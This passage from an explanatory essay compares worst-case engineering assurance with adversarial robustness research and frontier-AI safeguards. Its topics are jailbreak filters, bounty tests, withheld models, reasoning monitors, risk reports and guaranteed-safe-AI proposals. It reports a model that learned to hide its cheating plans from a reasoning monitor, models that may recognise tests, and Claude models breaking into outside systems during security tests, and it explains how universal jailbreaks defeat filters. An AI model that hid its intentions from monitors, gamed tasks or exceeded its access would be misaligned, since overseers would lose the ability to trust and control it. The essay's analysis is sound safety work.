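Training also took about eight times as much computation, because the search took seven steps for each update of the network and each step needs roughly as much computation as an ordinary update. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps. The networks had to be larger too. Very small networks trained against a strong attack learned nothing useful and gave the same answer for every picture.

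The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the task. On the digits, ordinary accuracy fell only from 99.2 to 98.8 per cent. Robust accuracy was 89.3 per cent, even though an attacker could change each pixel's value by up to 30 per cent of the full scale.

### Can a classifier be both accurate and robust?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the trade-off may be unavoidable. They constructed a problem in which a classifier must predict whether y is +1 or −1 from many measurements. The first equals y 95 per cent of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the others is mostly noise, drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a centre slightly on y's side of zero. If there are 10,000 of these weak measurements, centred on 0.03y, any one of them is almost useless, but their average has the right sign 99.9 per cent of the time.

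An opponent who can shift every measurement by 0.06 moves the centre of the weak measurements to −0.03y, so their average has the wrong sign 99.9 per cent of the time. The same shift hardly changes the first measurement.

A classifier that uses only the first measurement scores 95 per cent with or without an opponent. To do better, it has to side with the weak measurements when they contradict the first. Suppose it scores 99 per cent. It can then be wrong in at most a fifth of the cases where the first measurement misleads, since those make up 5 per cent of the total. In the rest it must side with the weak measurements. The opponent can make the other 95 per cent of cases look just like these, and the classifier will get at most a fifth of them right, or 19 per cent of the total. The general rule for this problem is

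robust accuracy ≤ (0.95/0.05) × ordinary error rate

More data cannot help, because the limit applies even to a classifier that knows all the probabilities exactly.

Like this example, Bode's theorem describes a trade-off that comes from the problem itself rather than the design method, but the theorem covers a broad class of real control loops, while the example is artificial. People easily recognise slightly altered photographs, which suggests that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on real pictures. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than computers on some image recognition tests, possibly because computers use faint patterns that people ignore. A classifier that had to ignore those patterns too would lose some accuracy.

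### More data and larger models

Later results suggest that much of the early loss in accuracy came from too little data and networks that were too small. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, an ordinarily trained network has 94.78 per cent ordinary accuracy and zero robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' model has 87.14 and 44.04 per cent, and the top entry, from 2024, has 93.68 and 73.71 per cent. The gap in ordinary accuracy has thus shrunk from almost 8 percentage points to about 1.

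The top entry used 300 million computer-generated pictures, 6,000 times as many as in CIFAR-10's training set. Other entries help separate the effects of data and network size. A 2021 method used 100 million generated pictures to train networks of three sizes, and robust accuracy rose with size, from 58.5 to 63.4 to 66.1 per cent. The largest of these designs had reached 57.1 per cent in 2020 without extra data, and it reached 70.7 per cent in 2023 with 50 million better generated pictures. Its ordinary accuracy rose from 85.3 to 93.3 per cent over the same three years, though improved training methods probably contributed.

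Progress has been slower on harder tests such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small pictures, and ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes of larger ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with undefended ones. The table combines that comparison with RobustBench scores.

| Test | Largest change per colour value (out of 255) | Ordinary accuracy of top robust model | Its robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of best undefended model |
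|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

The last column overstates how much accuracy is lost by making a model robust, because the best undefended models also have better designs. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with undefended models of the same design, the average gap was 8.5 points. That figure may be too low, since the undefended models were trained with older recipes. Only one of the 30 robust ImageNet models used extra training data, so robust models may still have room to improve.

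These standings had not changed by July 2026, when Bunzel noted that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. Robust accuracy may also have a ceiling. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a study in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90 per cent as models and data grew, partly because some of the altered pictures fooled people too. In control engineering terms, the uncertainty set was too wide, since it included pictures whose original label was no longer clearly right.

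### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing, unlike adversarial training, can prove that small changes to a picture won't change its label. The classifier labels many copies of the picture, each with different random noise added, and the most common label becomes the answer. A small change to the picture shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new distributions mostly overlap. If nearly all the copies received the same label before the change, the change cannot alter the answer.

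Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter worked out exactly how large a change the vote can withstand in 2019. In its simplest form, their certificate is

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p is the share of noisy copies that give the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The answer cannot change as long as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the colour values stays below R, with colours on a scale from 0 to 1. If σ is 0.25 and 99 per cent of copies agree, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or 0.58.

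An ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values. If the opponent spreads a change evenly over all of them, a radius of 0.58 covers a shift of only about 0.4 points per value on the 255-point scale. Covering every change of up to 4 points per value, as in the table, would take a radius of about 6.1.

More agreement among the copies does not help much. The computer estimates p from a sample, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, as with the reactor analysts' 59 runs. Even if 100,000 copies all agree, the computer can be 99.9 per cent confident only that p is above 0.99993, which limits R to about 0.95. More noise increases R but obscures the picture, which reduces ordinary accuracy. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet tests, accuracy was 67 per cent with σ at 0.25 and 44 per cent with σ at 1.

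Earlier work certified correct answers for 49 per cent of pictures at a radius of 0.5. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised this to 71 per cent in 2022 by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. Each answer still requires many runs of the classifier, and the certificate doesn't cover larger changes, such as turning the picture by a few degrees.

Other methods prove robustness to the per-pixel changes directly. The one model on RobustBench with such a proof has an accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 32.24 per cent by proof and 32.64 per cent under attack. The provable figure is therefore close to the model's true worst-case accuracy, but the model classifies only 44.73 per cent of unaltered images correctly.

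### What companies did

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reported on interviews at 28 organisations, most of them in fields such as cybersecurity, health care and government. Of the 25 that gave a clear answer, three said they secured their machine-learning systems against attack. Two of the 28 named altered inputs as the attack that would hurt them most, while ten named tampering with training data. One security analyst called attacks on machine learning "futuristic" and was more worried about fraudulent emails and ordinary malware.

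Later studies found similar attitudes. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people at companies who built machine-learning models or supplied data for them. Almost none had tested a model against attacks before release, and none reported monitoring for attacks afterwards.

These studies covered machine-learning security in general, so they are only indirect evidence about adversarial training. Most of the interviews took place before the best robust models existed. The studies may also miss defences that companies keep to themselves. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) mentions that industry may already have useful ways to prevent model copying that have never appeared in academic papers.

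### Why so few took it up

Lost accuracy is the obvious explanation. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 12 professionals, about two thirds of whom expected accuracy to suffer most if a project adopted security practices. Certified methods lose even more accuracy and often need larger models.

Whether the loss of accuracy is worth it depends on how often attacks happen. If every error does the same harm, Mądry and colleagues' model is worth using instead of the ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench only if attackers alter more than 15 per cent of the pictures. For the top 2024 model, the threshold is 1.5 per cent. If an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the 2024 model's threshold falls to about one picture in 6,700.

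Lost accuracy is a good reason for the developers of a photo-sorting app to reject the method, but a weaker one for a company that attackers target every day. It also explains little of what Siva Kumar and colleagues found in 2020, because only five of their 28 organisations had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning, and the others could hardly have rejected a defence for its effect on accuracy. Bunzel points out that papers on robust models rarely report how an undefended version would have done, so even informed buyers may not know how much accuracy they would lose.

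The uncertainty set is a more serious problem. Researchers chose small changes per pixel because they are easy to define and hard for people to see, but a real attacker seldom needs to hide the change so carefully. Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, note that someone who wants to fool an image classifier could simply adjust the contrast or keep trying pictures until one works. The 2025 paper on scaling training data adds that ordinary rotations and changes of colour can also defeat good classifiers. Adversarial training would therefore protect a company against a threat it might never meet, and could leave it open to simpler ones.

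It might also find cheaper protection outside the classifier, as refineries did with relief valves and shutdown systems. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) argues for this after reviewing well-known attacks on real systems, including some that academics carried out without meaning harm. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that most defences against mathematically optimised attacks on software that detects network intrusions are expensive and bring little benefit.

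Companies have also seen few losses. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners, and only three described incidents in which altered inputs had misled a model. Two of these incidents involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that they were deliberate. Practitioners who thought such attacks irrelevant mostly said that outsiders could not reach their data or had no reason to try. Organisations that had experienced or expected attacks had more protections in place.

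Some of this calm may be misplaced, since companies that don't monitor for attacks are unlikely to notice them. Mink and colleagues cite a serious case in which attackers got past the facial recognition system of Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, and impersonated its customers.

The lack of demand from buyers and regulators probably matters at least as much as the lack of losses. Aircraft makers have to show stability margins before a new aircraft can fly, and reactor operators had to pass the Appendix K calculation whether or not a pipe had ever broken. The practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed learned what their projects and compliance rules required, which almost never included attacks on machine learning. Responsibility was also often unclear. In the 2020 interviews, some organisations that bought machine learning as a service assumed the provider had already made it robust,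 so they had no reason to ask for robustness or pay extra for it. The European Union's AI Act may change this for some products, because it will require high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to cause mistakes.

Google did add a defence when one of its own products was at risk. Gmail uses a machine-learning model to identify the types of attached files, so it can send each one to the right malware scanner. Nasr and colleagues showed that attackers could make this model misidentify files, and Google's engineers then deployed a more robust version. The researchers wanted attacks to take enough effort that the model would no longer be the weakest part of the system, but they did not try to rule out every attack.

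## Safeguards on frontier AI models and what developers pay for them

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have accepted trade-offs for safety that most users of image classifiers never accepted. A model that can teach chemistry or find bugs in software might also help someone make a weapon or break into a network, and attackers have good reason to keep trying until it does. Developers therefore add filters and monitors, limit who may use a model, and set rules for how it should behave. They have published figures for the extra computation these safeguards require and the harmless requests they block, but much less about lost revenue.

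### Filters on every conversation

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can sometimes defeat this training with a jailbreak, a prompt written for that purpose. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the extra protection that Anthropic built around its model, Claude. One classifier reads the user's request. Another follows Claude's answer and estimates, after each word or piece of a word, how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the answer off.

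The classifiers learn from examples that another language model writes by following a list of rules called a constitution. The list names permitted subjects, such as high-school chemistry, and forbidden ones, such as obtaining restricted chemicals. When a new threat appears, engineers can edit the list and generate new examples.

To test a first version of the system, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to people who could make it answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took an active part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the system refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's public website, so Anthropic would have had great difficulty selling it.

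An improved version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted subjects. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and the computation needed to run Claude rose by 23.7 per cent. People who asked about chemistry received more of the extra refusals than other users. This version covered only chemical weapons, and when Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to a list that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74 per cent of traffic. As in control design, covering a wider set of cases reduced performance more.

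To set Anthropic's thresholds, Sharma and colleagues first fixed the false alarms they would tolerate, including at most half a percentage point more refusals on one set of everyday conversations. They then chose the values that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Pollack and colleagues had made the same choice when they tuned their Boeing 747 controllers. In worst-case design, the engineer instead fixes the protection first and then looks for the way to provide it that sacrifices the least.

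### How the overhead fell

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported a system that used much less compute. The paper compared four designs and counted a serious failure whenever a tester found an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Added computation (original design = 100) | Serious failures per million test queries | Share of real traffic refused |
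|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, better one if needed | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Reading the request and answer together more than halved the rate of serious failures but raised the cost by half. Most of the later savings came from checking in two stages. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂, and the first passes on a share p of the traffic, then

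average cost = c₁ + p × c₂

In the third design, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on 10 per cent of traffic, so the average compute was about 0.43 times c₂. The fourth design replaced the first classifier with a probe, which takes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude already computes while it writes. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per word or piece of a word, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. That makes c₁ almost zero, so with 5.5 per cent of traffic passed on, the average compute falls to 0.055 times c₂, about an eighth of the third design's average.

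The first check can be overcautious, because a flagged request only gets a closer look. Safety then depends on that first check, just as it depends on the delay measurement in a controller that slows down only when it measures a long delay.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that computational overhead fell from 23.7 per cent to roughly 1 per cent, and that refusals fell by 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. These comparisons mix different baselines. The 1 per cent figure is for traffic on Claude Opus 4.0, a large model, and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to a larger model's computation. In the like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by only about a third. The saving in computation is better supported, since 3.5 per cent of the old 23.7 per cent overhead is 0.8 per cent, close to the reported figure. Some of that saving came from using a newer,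 more efficient model as the classifier.

The improvement in protection is less certain than the reduction in cost. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts on the final design, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the original. If the final design failed at the same rate as the original, testers would have expected about 3.7 failures, with a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none.

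Other safeguards still require substantial computing power or make models less useful. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chips for running AI models, reports that OpenAI monitors its Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever customers have it use tools, which OpenAI says takes a significant amount of computing. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) tested combinations of guard models and found that usefulness fell as protection improved. One small guard cut successful attacks by 54 per cent and usefulness by 0.8 per cent. A set of three cut attacks by 94.2 per cent and usefulness by 9.9 per cent. Adding a fourth improved protection by only 1.2 percentage points and reduced usefulness by another 1.6 points.

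### Holding back a model, or part of one

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave it only to selected cyber defenders and providers of critical software, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

On 9 June Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. If its classifiers detect a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. *Behold Mythos!* adds requests about building cutting-edge AI to the list. Anthropic said at the launch that fewer than 5 per cent of sessions involved a switch.

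The effect on individual users varies widely around that average. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, so a biologist would lose the new model for most of her work, while a web designer might never notice the safeguards. Silicon Canals reported that routine questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and cancer were going to Opus 4.8. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had described its settings as "deliberately more conservative" and expected them to affect fewer harmless requests over time. Business customers also had to let the company keep their data for 30 days so it could look for attacks spread over many requests.

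These safeguards made Fable 5 a worse product than an unguarded version would have been, but they also made it possible to sell the model widely. Anthropic had said it would not do that with this class of model until it had strong enough safeguards, and it accepted overly broad ones so that it could release Fable 5 sooner. Whether the safeguards cost Anthropic money therefore depends on whether the alternative is an unguarded release or no wide release.

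The restriction on Mythos Preview is a clearer sacrifice, though its size is unknown. Anthropic was short of computing capacity in June and planned to remove Fable 5 from its subscription plans after two weeks, until it had more capacity. A company that cannot serve everyone loses less by turning some customers away. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. This claim is hard to check because a company's accounts do not show the sales it chose not to make.

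Developers have also given up time. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved, both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

### Readable reasoning and unfinished tasks

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a person or another model can check it for signs of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), OpenAI's Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues penalised a model during training whenever its reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. A little of this training made the model better at the tasks, but with more of it the model learned to cheat without mentioning its plan.

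They concluded that developers may have to leave the reasoning alone and accept somewhat worse behaviour or performance, which they called a "monitorability tax". A second OpenAI study, published that December, found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly. The smaller model's reasoning is easier to monitor, but it needs more computation. Neither study reports how far OpenAI accepts these trade-offs in its commercial products. Accepting them may also do less to help monitoring in future. In November 2026 OpenAI's Wang and colleagues reported, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, that the ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

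Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability and above completing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). If a model can finish a job only by working around a rule, it must fail the job. For example, an office assistant that needs a file it has no permission to open should leave its report unfinished, even if it could easily find another way in.

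This rule has the form of a worst-case requirement because it applies to every task, however valuable. But Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide its models only from 2027. Nobody can yet measure how many tasks the models would fail under the rule, or how reliably they would follow it.

### Costs that governments impose

Anthropic chose the safeguards on Fable 5, but the US government imposed a much larger burden on the company three days after the launch. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. Customers regained access 19 days later, on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

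An executive order that month had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but an October 2026 Lawfare article calls the result a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" in its title.

State laws ask for less but are more predictable. The Paypers, in *New York RAISE Act*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describe the main ones:

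| Law | In force from | What large developers must do |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

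None of these duties sets a level of safety that a model must reach, whereas the 2,200°F limit did set one for reactor fuel. A developer writes its own framework and must publish it. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 per cent of that threshold. Compliance will take staff time, but the duties do not directly require a developer to make its model slower or less capable.

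The Illinois audits could have more effect if auditors had something definite to check, but Cotra doubts that they do. She argues that companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An aircraft inspector, by contrast, can check a 6-decibel margin because engineers agreed long ago on what it means.

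### A waiting period before the next model

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) set out principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and broader control of the pace of development. Amodei still opposes a complete pause.

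The speed limit is the most specific of these. After training a new frontier model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research on the next one. AI already does a growing share of that research, and Amodei fears a loop in which each model builds its successor faster than people can check either model.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the wait on its own. It also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Parekh notes that the company's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, so investors do not seem to have expected the delay to do much damage. Anthropic proposes a 60-day wait if the law makes its American rivals wait too, and the gap between that and the 14 days it accepted alone is a rough sign of how much competition matters.

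Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much the wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In the forecast, a 60-day wait delayed it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two. The effect is small because researchers can carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The estimate depends on an uncertain forecast, but this reason applies whenever successive models are close in ability.

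Some critics want a longer delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer wholly inadequate. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected from the other side, calling the plan "regulatory capture", according to the December 2026 Axios story *AI leaders beg*. The term usually means that established companies are using regulation to protect themselves from competitors. That charge fits the risk assessments and resident evaluators better than the waiting period. The assessments and evaluators would take a larger share of a small company's budget than of Anthropic's. The waiting period would fall mainly on companies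 with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and a company that was still catching up might not have to wait. But the waiting period would also slow a challenger whose new model had just overtaken the leaders.

### Is any of this worst-case assurance?

For a jailbreak filter, the natural uncertainty set is every conversation a user could have with the model. Anthropic does not claim to cover that set. It wrote at the launch of Fable 5 that it is "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks", which are attacks that work on most questions in a field. It aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect and stop them before they are widely used. Google's engineers had a similar aim when they strengthened Gmail's file classifier.

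Testing cannot fill the gap, because testers may miss an attack that someone else finds. Paid testers of the third design in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison found no universal jailbreak that drew answers as detailed as an unguarded model's. Experts outside the paid programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. Fable 5 survived more than 1,000 hours of a similar public test, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief trial.

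Some of the reassuring arithmetic also depends on failures being independent. Sharma and colleagues sketch a model in which an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer about each step of a long process. If the attacker needs detailed answers for all of ten steps, the chance of success is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. This calculation would not hold for a universal jailbreak, which would make the steps succeed together. They present the model only as an illustration, and they concentrated on universal jailbreaks because those are the attacks most likely to help someone through a whole process.

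Withholding a model comes closest to a worst-case safeguard. Someone without access to Mythos Preview cannot jailbreak it with any prompt, including one nobody has thought of. The method is as crude as a refinery's shutdown valve and sacrifices much more, because it also blocks every harmless use. It does not protect against misuse by people with access, or against what the model might do inside the company.

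Simple barriers can fail too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment online. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases, and the company later scanned about 481 million. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the company's document, mentions a gap in Anthropic's chemical and biological classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. A filter's measured success rate does not cover periods when part of the filter is missing.

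Anthropic relies on a written argument to address harm that a model might cause by itself. Its *Risk Report* (2026) judges it "very unlikely" that Anthropic's models have a severe, general misalignment that nobody has noticed. Four weaker claims support this judgement, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of how they behave. The claims are stronger together than individually only if they do not share a flaw. The report lists one possible flaw, that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If so, good behaviour in tests of both old and new models could be misleading for the same reason.

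METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They had seen only Anthropic's internal version, which included examples missing from the public one that made the company's monitoring look weaker. Anthropic could have vetoed or cut their review but did neither.

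Limited ability can be a sound reason for thinking a machine is safe. A motor too weak to hurt anyone doesn't need a worst-case controller. But this argument requires an upper limit on what the machine can do, and that limit has to hold over time. In June, METR (2026) could not establish such a limit for Mythos 5 from its tests alone, because the model did too well on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR therefore relied partly on trends and on information from Anthropic when it judged that the model probably could not automate long research projects.

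The limit of what AI models can do is also rising quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the length of software task a model can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase each year. An AI model whose safety depends on what it cannot do needs a new analysis with every substantial improvement, just as a rocket's controller needs one when the payload changes.

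In November METR assessed a different danger, that AI might speed up AI research beyond anyone's control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The reviewers had much more access this time. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence they found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping competitors. Proposed mathematical proofs of safety would replace such judgements with claims that outsiders could check.

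## Proposals for mathematical safety guarantees on advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) presents the most developed plan for such proofs. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, co-wrote it.

Proponents of mathematical guarantees argue that tests alone cannot show that a powerful AI system is safe. If a driverless car covers a million miles without a person intervening, they write, it probably fails less than once in a million miles. This is weak evidence, since a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of passing the same test. The result also holds only while conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive once they are used to driverless cars. An AI might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

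### A model, a specification and a verifier

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that a safe AI system should come with three things. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world that the model describes, or puts a limit on the probability that it does not. In simplified form:

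world model: (state, action) → a set of probability distributions over what happens next

specification: (policy, world model) → a number from 0 to 1

verifier: calculates that number, or a bound on it

The policy is the AI's rule for choosing actions. The world model gives a set of probability distributions because its designers may not know the true probabilities. This set is like the uncertainty sets in robust control, except that designers can add probabilities where they have them.

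Each part can be weak or strong, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options:

| Part | Lowest level | An intermediate level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, only assumptions hidden in the training data | Models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | None needed, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | None | Hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to define | Everything people might want, in every context |
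| Verifier | No numerical guarantee | Automated search for inputs that cause failures | A proof short enough for people to read and check |

### Proving that a tank will not overflow

Suppose an AI runs the pump that fills a town's water tank, and tries to pump when electricity is cheap. The tank holds 100 cubic metres, and the fire service needs at least 20 in reserve. If the tank contains x now, an hour later it contains

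x⁺ = x + a − d

where a is what the AI pumps in, at most 20, and d is what the town uses. Meter records suggest that d is always between 5 and 15, so the engineers use that range in their world model. Their specification is that x must stay between 20 and 100.

They can enforce it with a gatekeeper, a simple program that sits between the AI and the pump and accepts a only if

35 − x ≤ a ≤ 105 − x

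The lower limit on pumping protects the reserve if the town uses 15, and the upper limit prevents an overflow if the town uses only 5. The pump can always satisfy both limits. The AI has to pump at least 15 when the tank is down to 20, and at most 5 when the tank is full. So a tank that starts between the reserve level and full always stays in that range.

This proof does not depend on how the AI works. The AI could be a neural network that nobody understands, and the town could replace it with a newer one without changing the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues consider this an important advantage, because testers have to start again with every new AI system, while specifications and methods of proof can be reused.

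The guarantee reduces ordinary performance a little. The town typically uses 10 cubic metres an hour, so in practice the AI can let the level vary only between 25 and 95. This range gives it an eighth less usable storage than it would have if the town always used exactly 10.

If a water main bursts and the town draws 40 an hour, the proof no longer applies. Adding 40 to the set would not help, because no controller can keep the tank above 20 for long with a pump that supplies only 20 an hour. The specification also omits water quality, so if the pump could draw from a contaminated well, the AI could poison the town while meeting the specification.

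### An uncertainty set for the open world

The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that nobody can write down an uncertainty set for a general-purpose assistant. The engineers needed only one range of numbers for the tank, but an assistant answers questions from millions of people, and whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can allow for its own errors. If the chance that it is wrong is at most ε in each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability of at least

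(1 − ε)ⁿ

over n steps. If the tank's model has a 0.1 per cent chance of being wrong in any hour, the guarantee is worth 97.6 per cent over a day but only about 0.02 per cent over a year. To guarantee 99 per cent over a year, the engineers would have to show that the hourly chance of error was below about one in 870,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited time, watching for signs that the model is wrong, and keeping a backup controller ready. A flow meter could detect the burst main, for example, and alert an operator.

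They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans, accurate models of the world must be possible. This is less convincing, because an AI could carry out a harmful plan with a model that is accurate only for that plan, while a safety proof needs one that is accurate for everything the AI might do.

Their most general reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. Outsiders could then challenge them, as environmental groups challenged the AEC's assumptions about emergency cooling. This would improve on safety arguments that outsiders cannot check, though an explicit assumption can still be wrong.

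People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing what a person might do, without probabilities, and requiring the AI to be safe in every case. This can be very conservative. Suppose a pedestrian stands a metre from a traffic lane and could step towards it at any moment, at 2 metres per second. A driverless car that starts braking after 0.2 seconds, and slows by 7 metres per second every second, can guarantee not to hit the pedestrian only at about 15 kilometres per hour or less. Human drivers pass pedestrians at 50 kilometres per hour because they judge the probability of one stepping out to be low.

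The specification is just as difficult. As a starting point, Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and a different event would have led to a better one. Someone still has to choose the default and decide how good or bad each outcome is. They admit that using the definition in a realistic world model would be a challenge, "to put it mildly".

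Their more practical suggestions are for narrow domains, such as computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, AI chips that work only in approved places, and DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. A synthesiser could check orders against a list of known sequences, but to block every dangerous sequence, including new ones, it would need a model of how molecules cause disease.

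### ARIA changes its plan

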